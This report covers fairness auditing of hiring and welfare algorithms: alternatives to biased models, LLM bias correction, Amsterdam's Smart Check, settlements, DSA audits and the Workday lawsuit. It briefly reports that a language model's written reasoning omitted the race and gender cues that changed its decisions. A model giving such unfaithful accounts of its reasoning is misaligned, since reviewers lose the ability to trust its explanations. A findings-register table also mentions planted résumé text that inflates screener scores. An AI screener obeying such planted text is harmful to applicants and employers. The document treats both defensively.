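A less discriminatory alternative is another model or procedure that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. At the third step of a US disparate impact case, the claimant loses unless they show that the employer had such an alternative.

Developers can often find candidate models with little effort, because training the same kind of model with different settings, inputs or random starting points tends to produce many versions that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. In an invented example, an employer compares three models on 2,000 past applicants whom experts have assessed.

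| Model | Agrees with the experts | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A (in use) | 81.0% | 0.72 |
| B | 80.6% | 0.86 |
| C | 74.0% | 0.97 |

Model C makes 140 more mistakes than Model A, so an employer could reasonably reject C. Model B makes only eight more than A, a difference that sampling error could easily produce, so there seems to be no good reason to keep A instead of B.

B may still be open to legal dispute, especially if US courts accept the Office of Legal Counsel's stricter test for alternatives. According to Weerts, under Dutch law an alternative can be reasonable even if it costs slightly more or is slightly less effective, and a court could ask the organisation to show that it took reasonable steps to look for one.

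If the employer picked model B from 200 candidate models because of its ratio, part of the improvement is probably luck. The employer should test B on applicants whose data was not used to choose it, at the cut-off it will use, and for each job. It should also keep a record of the models it rejected to show how thoroughly it searched.

### Estimating the best trade-off from small models

Claimants rarely have the data or computing power to build an alternative to a vendor's model. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose a way to show that a better model could exist without having to build one. Their method estimates the Pareto frontier, the curve of the lowest prediction error achievable at each size of gap between two groups. If the disputed model lies well above that curve, its developer could have reduced the gap without making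 predictions worse.

The claimant trains small models with different penalties for inequality, plots the error and gap of each, and fits a curve through the best ones. The fitted formula has this form:

$$\text{lowest error} = C_1 + \frac{C_2}{N^{C_3}} + \frac{C_2}{D^{C_4}} + h(\text{gap})$$

Here $N$ is the size of the model, $D$ is the number of training examples, and $h$ is a curve with three more constants. $N$ and $D$ move the curve up or down without changing its shape. Once the claimant knows the constants, they can enter the vendor's much larger $N$ and $D$ to calculate where the frontier should lie. They still need test data, a small sample of the training data, and the vendor's values of $N$ and $D$, all of which the vendor might have to supply.

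Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven small models could be enough. But the fit has seven unknown constants, so a claimant who trained only seven models would have no extra ones to check it against. In their experiments, the researchers used 100 penalties and trained a model three times with each.

The derivation assumes that group membership shifts everyone's log-odds of a good outcome by the same amount. It also assumes that the best achievable models fall short of a perfect predictor by an amount that does not depend on the pattern in the training data, and that this shortfall affects both groups' average predictions equally. Finally, it assumes that a person's other characteristics are unrelated to their group. The researchers relaxed this last assumption in their experiments, and the formula still fitted well.

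But all the experiments used synthetic data describing 10,000 people with 20 numbers each. They varied the size of the model but not the amount of data, and several different sets of constants fitted about equally well. The gap in the formula is a difference between average predicted probabilities, not an impact ratio at a cut-off of 70.

Cen and colleagues call the method conservative because the true frontier is at least as good as the models someone has found. That is right for the small models the claimant trains, but the extrapolation to a large model can be too optimistic if the assumptions fail. For now, the method seems more useful for persuading a judge to order access to the real model, a use the researchers also suggest, than for proving that an alternative exists.

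### Correcting a language model

An employer that buys access to a language model usually can't retrain it. The easiest correction is to delete names from résumés, although this leaves other proxies for race and sex in place. The next easiest is to tell the model not to discriminate.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested both approaches and a third, which changes the model's internal calculations. Its four anti-bias instructions, one from an earlier study, ranged from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles. With simple prompts, the instructions kept the difference in interview rates between otherwise identical Black and White candidates close to zero.

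The instructions stopped working when the prompt became more realistic. After the researchers added a company's name and location and a description of its culture, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. When the details were about Meta, the gaps for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were 6 to 9 points. Asking these models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

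All the significant gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, even after the researchers deleted Meta's language about diversity. An employer that assumed the model was biased against Black candidates and women, and adjusted it to favour them, would have widened the gaps.

The models' explanations did not help reveal the bias. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which changing the demographic cue had changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

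Deleting names also failed to equalize outcomes. The researchers added membership of an alumni network to anonymous résumés, from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges. Colleges also differ in prestige, so this alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

For the third approach, the researchers used the fact that each layer of a language model represents text as a long list of numbers. They averaged these numbers over texts about one group, did the same for the other group, and took the difference as a direction that represents race or gender. While the model reads a résumé, the edit moves its position along that direction to the midpoint between the groups:

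$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Here $v$ is the original list of numbers, $u$ is the direction (scaled to length 1), and $b$ is the midpoint. The part of $v$ at right angles to $u$ stays the same.

Across four models with downloadable weights, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case and usually below 1. It also worked for the college cue, even though the researchers had derived the direction from other material. This supports their view that the models were inferring race. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

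These results are the best argument for editing, but they cover only comparisons of Black with White candidates and men with women, without detailed job descriptions. To edit a model, an employer needs access to its internals, which vendors of closed models don't normally give. The edit addresses only the effect of perceived race or gender, not the effect of neutral rules such as a penalty for career breaks.

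No direct replication on newer models seems to exist, and related work is mixed. *DSO* (2025) reduced gender bias in models that chose between pictures of job candidates, changing less than 0.005% of their parameters and with little loss of ability. But *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can make others worse, so an employer that corrects for race should retest for age, disability and religion.

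Editing a model can also change its outputs without removing the information behind them. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), a simple method pushed Llama-2-7B towards the opposite gender's words in 92.6% of cases. A small classifier could then recover the original gender from the model's internal state 99.3% of the time, up from 78.1% before the change. The method differs from Karvonen and Marks's, so this doesn't contradict their results. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) examined a model whose ordinary decisions looked fair. When researchers amplified the model's internal differences between names from different racial groups, approvals could turn into denials. A corrected model therefore needs new tests whenever its prompts or uses change.

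### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It tested the model for bias, corrected the bias it found and then tried the model on real applicants, so the case shows how well a careful correction worked in practice.

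Amsterdam's welfare fraud model used 15 inputs, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its developers trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people on benefits. The city admitted the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

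The city chose to compare the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. In the first test, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. The developers then reweighted the training data by nationality. They gave cases with errors less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one, and did the reverse for cases without errors.

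| Process | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | No correction attempted |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The correction had side effects even before the pilot. Among the applicants the first model flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch were flagged wrongly. Reweighting closed the gap the city had chosen to correct but widened this one, as happens with competing fairness measures when base rates differ. It also increased the disparity between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

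The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The cut-off was probably too low for ordinary applicants, a problem that raising it would have fixed. Nobody has explained why the disparities reversed.

Chance may be part of the explanation. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would give a z of about 1.8, just short of significance. If it wrongly flagged 25% of the men, z would be about 2.5, which is significant. A pilot of this size could detect a large new disparity but not confirm that a small one had disappeared.

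### What the city and its critics concluded

Before the pilot, *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Afterwards, openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reported that the model had appeared to outperform the old method and produce fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The platform's account conflicts with Lighthouse Reports' account of the model's performance. Both are open to doubt, because Lighthouse Reports relied on totals that the city calculated, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

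Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible, ended the project in November 2023 because the city could not be sure of preventing discrimination. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

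Critics thought further refinement would not address the main problem. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave discrimination against migrant women, or against those in particular neighbourhoods. He recommended stopping because the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk. The Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients, had objected in 2022 that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

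The critics have the better case on Smart Check itself, because the model found too few additional errors to justify even an uncertain risk of discrimination. But stopping it returned applicants to caseworkers whose decisions the city had also found to be biased, in their case against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on bias in the human process but has postponed it several times.

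Weerts thinks such systems can work in some cases if organisations build them properly. But in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, she questions whether the money needed to do so would be better spent on preventing fraud. An organisation that drops a tool should measure the process that replaces it in the same way, with the same groups and definition of a wrongful decision.

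## Following findings through: retests, orders, compensation and withdrawal

Amsterdam dropped the tool in response to its findings. Most organisations keep the system and promise to repair it, so someone has to check that the repair was made, worked, and did not create a new problem. Someone also has to decide what to do for the people the system has already rejected.

### A register of findings

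An organisation can track its findings in a simple table. The deadlines and thresholds here are illustrative.

| Entry | Unequal pass rates | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Women pass at 0.70 times the men's rate | Planted text raises scores |
| Owner | Head of recruitment | Head of security |
| Deadline | 90 days | 30 days |
| Limit until then | No automatic rejections | A recruiter checks the résumé behind every high score |
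| Evidence needed to close it | Ratio above 0.8 on new applicants, even at the low end of its 95% interval | No success in 300 independent attempts by an attacker who knows the repair |
| Who closes it | Internal audit | An outside tester |

The owner needs the power to make the change. If only the vendor can retrain the model, the owner should be someone at the employer who can switch the screener off or withhold payment, because the vendor's engineers don't answer to the employer.

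Interim limits on a system's use matter because harm continues during repairs. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply each month, and 300 men and 210 women pass. If women passed at the same rate as men, 90 more of them would pass each month. Over a 90-day repair period with no limit on use, about 270 more women would miss out.

### A retest that could fail

The retest needs applications that nobody used to design the repair, and the easiest way to get them is to wait for new ones. It also needs enough applications to give a precise result. If 60 of 200 men and 54 of 200 women pass the repaired screener, the impact ratio is 0.90, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.66 to 1.23, so the repair may have done nothing. With 2,000 men and 2,000 women and the same pass rates, the interval is about 0.82 to 0.99.

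Results can also improve without any repair. An auditor who tests 100 jobs and flags the five worst has probably flagged some that scored badly partly by chance, and those will tend to score better on a retest. A different mix of applicants can have the same effect. The best protection is to run the old and new versions on the same new applications. If the old version now also scores 0.88, the improvement didn't come from the repair.

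The tester should then compare the groups that the finding did not mention, because closing one gap can widen another, as it did in Amsterdam. The tester should also repeat the security tests.

Whoever made the repair should supply the evidence but not close the finding. If an executive decides not to fix the problem, the register should record it as "accepted" rather than "fixed", with the executive's name and a review date.

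### When to audit again

Like a new model or cut-off, a new kind of job should trigger a new audit, or at least a review. A shift in who applies is harder to notice. Lenders often measure such shifts with the population stability index:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (n_i - o_i)\,\ln\frac{n_i}{o_i}$$

Here $o_i$ is the share of applicants in score band $i$ at the time of the audit, and $n_i$ is the share now. Suppose the low, middle and high bands held 30%, 40% and 30% of applicants and now hold 10%, 35% and 55%. The index is about 0.38. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is minor and one above 0.25 warrants investigation. The employer should also calculate the index for each protected group, because a large shift in a small group barely changes the overall index.

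### Reopening past decisions

A repair helps only future applicants. In the example, 790 women were rejected each month, and nobody can say which 90 of them would have passed under equal rates. The employer can review all 790, which takes about 66 hours at five minutes each, or invite them all to be considered for current vacancies. But it can't give anyone a job that someone else now holds. A full correction is easier when the decision was about money.

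The Dutch student-grant agency, DUO, had to make such a correction. Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and DUO selected some of them for checks that could include a home visit. From 2012, it used a risk profile based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents got higher scores.

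In 2023, Dutch journalists reported that the students accused of fraud were overwhelmingly from migrant backgrounds. The government commissioned the accountancy firm PwC to investigate, and PwC found that the checks had disproportionately affected students from these backgrounds, although ethnicity was not in the profile. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, acknowledged indirect discrimination and apologised in March 2024. That November, the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 current and former students for fines and reclaimed grants.

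Some of these students had probably broken the rules, but sorting them from the others would have meant relying on evidence from checks that the state had just admitted were discriminatory. Repaying everyone is expensive, but it avoids making each student prove their innocence years later. Repayment depends on records of who was checked and what they paid, so an organisation that discovers a disparity should stop any routine deletion of decision records, within the limits of privacy law.

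### Targets, bans and payments

American authorities have tried several other remedies. The companies settled all three cases below, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

In 2019, researchers showed that Facebook could deliver ads to skewed audiences even when the advertiser chose a broad one. In 2022, the US Justice Department alleged that Meta's systems for targeting and delivering housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta agreed to meet numerical targets, retire one of its targeting tools, build a system to correct the delivery of housing ads, and pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act.

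The targets limit the difference between the people eligible to see an ad and the people Meta shows it to. If women are 50% of the eligible audience but receive 62% of the views, the difference is 12 points. By the end of 2023, among housing ads with enough views to measure, the difference had to be 10 points or less for 91.7% of ads by sex and 81.0% by estimated race or ethnicity. Guidehouse, a consultancy, checked the figures. Court oversight was due to last until June 2026.

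An outside evaluation by Imana, Shen, Heidemann and Korolova in 2025 found that the new system reduced the differences but also raised the advertiser's cost per person reached, so the same budget showed the ad to fewer people. The settlement measured views rather than the number of people reached, and it did not stop Meta from closing a gap by showing an ad to fewer members of the favoured group. Because a precise target is easy to verify, it is especially important to choose one that reflects what people lose.

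The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) banned Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, from using its facial recognition system. Rite Aid had used the system in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of theft. The FTC alleged in December 2023 that the system produced thousands of false matches, that staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers, and that false matches were more likely in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. It also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it.

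The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The company also had to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms built from them, and tell third parties to do the same. Deletion stops a company from continuing to benefit from data it should not have had. But customers received no money under the order, which came more than three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the system. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, so the case offers little evidence on whether a ban changes a company's later conduct.

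Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest in July 2025. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants, and that another rule automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. She also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest agreed to stop both practices, test its models regularly, keep an inventory of them and report to the attorney general.

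This order is the closest to the register described above, because it requires Earnest to keep looking for disparities after removing the known causes. The test results are not public, so outsiders can't yet tell whether lending has become more equal. The case shows that states can act on disparate impact while federal agencies retreat from it.

### When researchers name the companies

Most audits are not backed by a regulator, and publicity may be the only pressure on companies to act on the findings. The best-known test of the effect of publicity began with *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of three commercial systems that guessed people's sex from photographs. All three made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

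*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies the first study had not named. The table shows error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first study | First test | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
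| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the original audit. The software's overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the companies did not close the gap by making it worse for everyone else.

Publicity is a likely cause, given the timing and size of the changes. But the first test did not include Amazon or Kairos, so their systems may have been improving too, from a worse start. Five companies are also too few to rule out other differences between them. The retest reused the first test's photographs, which the named companies had a strong incentive to study. A retest on new faces would have shown whether the software had improved in general or mainly on that benchmark.

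Some companies later withdrew products or features altogether. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, during the protests over policing, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire features that infer sex and age. The companies faced so many pressures by then that it is hard to attribute these decisions to any single audit.

Publicity also works best on well-known companies with a product they can improve quickly. It has less effect when results stay private, and most employers' results have stayed private under New York's hiring law.

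### Europe's duty to answer the auditor

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires audited companies to put their response to the findings on record. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The audits cover matters such as illegal content, advertising and recommendation systems rather than hiring, but the same follow-up procedure could work for any system.

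The auditor's conclusion on each obligation is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it is not "positive", the auditor adds recommendations, and the platform has a month to adopt a written report on what it will do. The platform can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures, so *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) slightly overstates the rule when it describes corrective measures as mandatory. The platform must still comply with the underlying law.

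According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), the auditing firm EY examined 352 obligations across five services and reached 21 negative conclusions. Google says it had already remedied 18 of these. It fixed 11 during the audited year, including nine left over from the previous audit, and EY assessed all 11 repairs. Google says it fixed the other seven after the audited year ended, so those repairs have not yet been independently verified.

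The answers vary in quality even within the report. EY found that one YouTube policy was missing in 16 of the EU's 24 official languages. Google gives the month in which it published the missing versions and links to examples. Another 23 policies were missing in two languages. For these, Google commits to little beyond an assessment, since it promises to act afterwards only "to the extent necessary and appropriate".

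The report from X (2025) has the same fields for measures, dates and results, but all of them are marked "not applicable". The auditor, BDO, had made no recommendations. Its comments concerned obligations that nothing had triggered during the year, such as handling large numbers of bad reports from official flaggers. BDO gave no opinion on ten other obligations, including the assessment of risks to society, because the European Commission was investigating them and BDO lacked documents explaining the Commission's case.

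In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million over deceptive design, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. These were among the matters on which X's auditor, BDO, had given no opinion, so the duty to answer the auditor produced nothing on the issues the regulator considered most serious.

### Whether the platforms are improving

KPMG (2026) found that negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6% between the first two rounds of audits, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. But there is almost no sign of progress at the level of whole platforms. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that every platform except Wikipedia had negative conclusions in the first round, and that 19 received negative opinions in the second.

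These figures are compatible because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. Google's services had about 70 audited obligations each. If each obligation independently had a 6% chance of failing, only about 1% of such services would pass them all. Even at a 1% chance of failing, about half would get a negative opinion. Google reasonably complains that this rule gives a misleading picture of compliance. A reader should follow individual findings from one year to the next and ignore the overall opinion.

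It is less clear that fewer negative conclusions mean safer platforms. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that platforms had set some of the compliance benchmarks themselves. Its *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that auditors of the societal risk duties mostly checked whether a platform had documented a process and linked each risk to a measure. Better paperwork could therefore account for some of the improvement. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, argues that a badly designed standard can lend credibility to inadequate audits.

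In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined first-round audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. They also cite research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain test accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although these accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that explanations existed would have missed this.

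Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors create simulated users and record what the platform shows them. This method would suit retests particularly well, because the auditor could run the same simulated users before and after a repair.

### The case against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* could determine how far a vendor is liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

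Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used its screening tools and was rejected every time. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours, and that the plaintiffs argue the name of Mobley's college, Morehouse, could have revealed his race. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its tools assess qualifications. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed.

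In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a nationwide age discrimination claim against Workday (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2025). *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) describes the standard for this step as a low bar. HR Dive (2026) reports that in March 2026 Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Law360's timeline of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, adds that she kept the California claims in June and refused Workday an early appeal in July.

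A California federal court ruled in May 2026 that Workday does not have to hand over its bias-testing data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Workday's lawyers had selected the data, and the tests were run for legal advice, not business use. The court also held that Workday did not waive its right to keep the data confidential by telling customers that it tested for bias.

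Maatman and colleagues, who work for a law firm, advise companies to run bias tests under their lawyers' direction. This may protect a company in court, but it can keep results from the people who have to fix the system. A register that engineers and managers use every week has an obvious business purpose, so it would probably be harder to keep confidential. A buyer should give little weight to a vendor's statement that it tests for bias if the vendor won't show the results.

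On 14 September, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of applicants nationwide over race, sex and disability as well as age. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday, in its response of 10 November, opposes the request and wants the court to break up the group suing over age, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them, that employers decide whom to reject, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the available data do not include it.

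Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. If that count is right, many plaintiffs may never have been scored. But the count is little evidence of whether the features discriminate. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications. Rejection is the usual result with or without the software, so only comparing rates could reveal a difference.

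Workday's customers hold most of the records needed for such a comparison. In May, the court refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data because it found that Workday did not control the data. Lin is due to hear arguments on the group claims on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its members could still sue individually, but few could probably afford the evidence.
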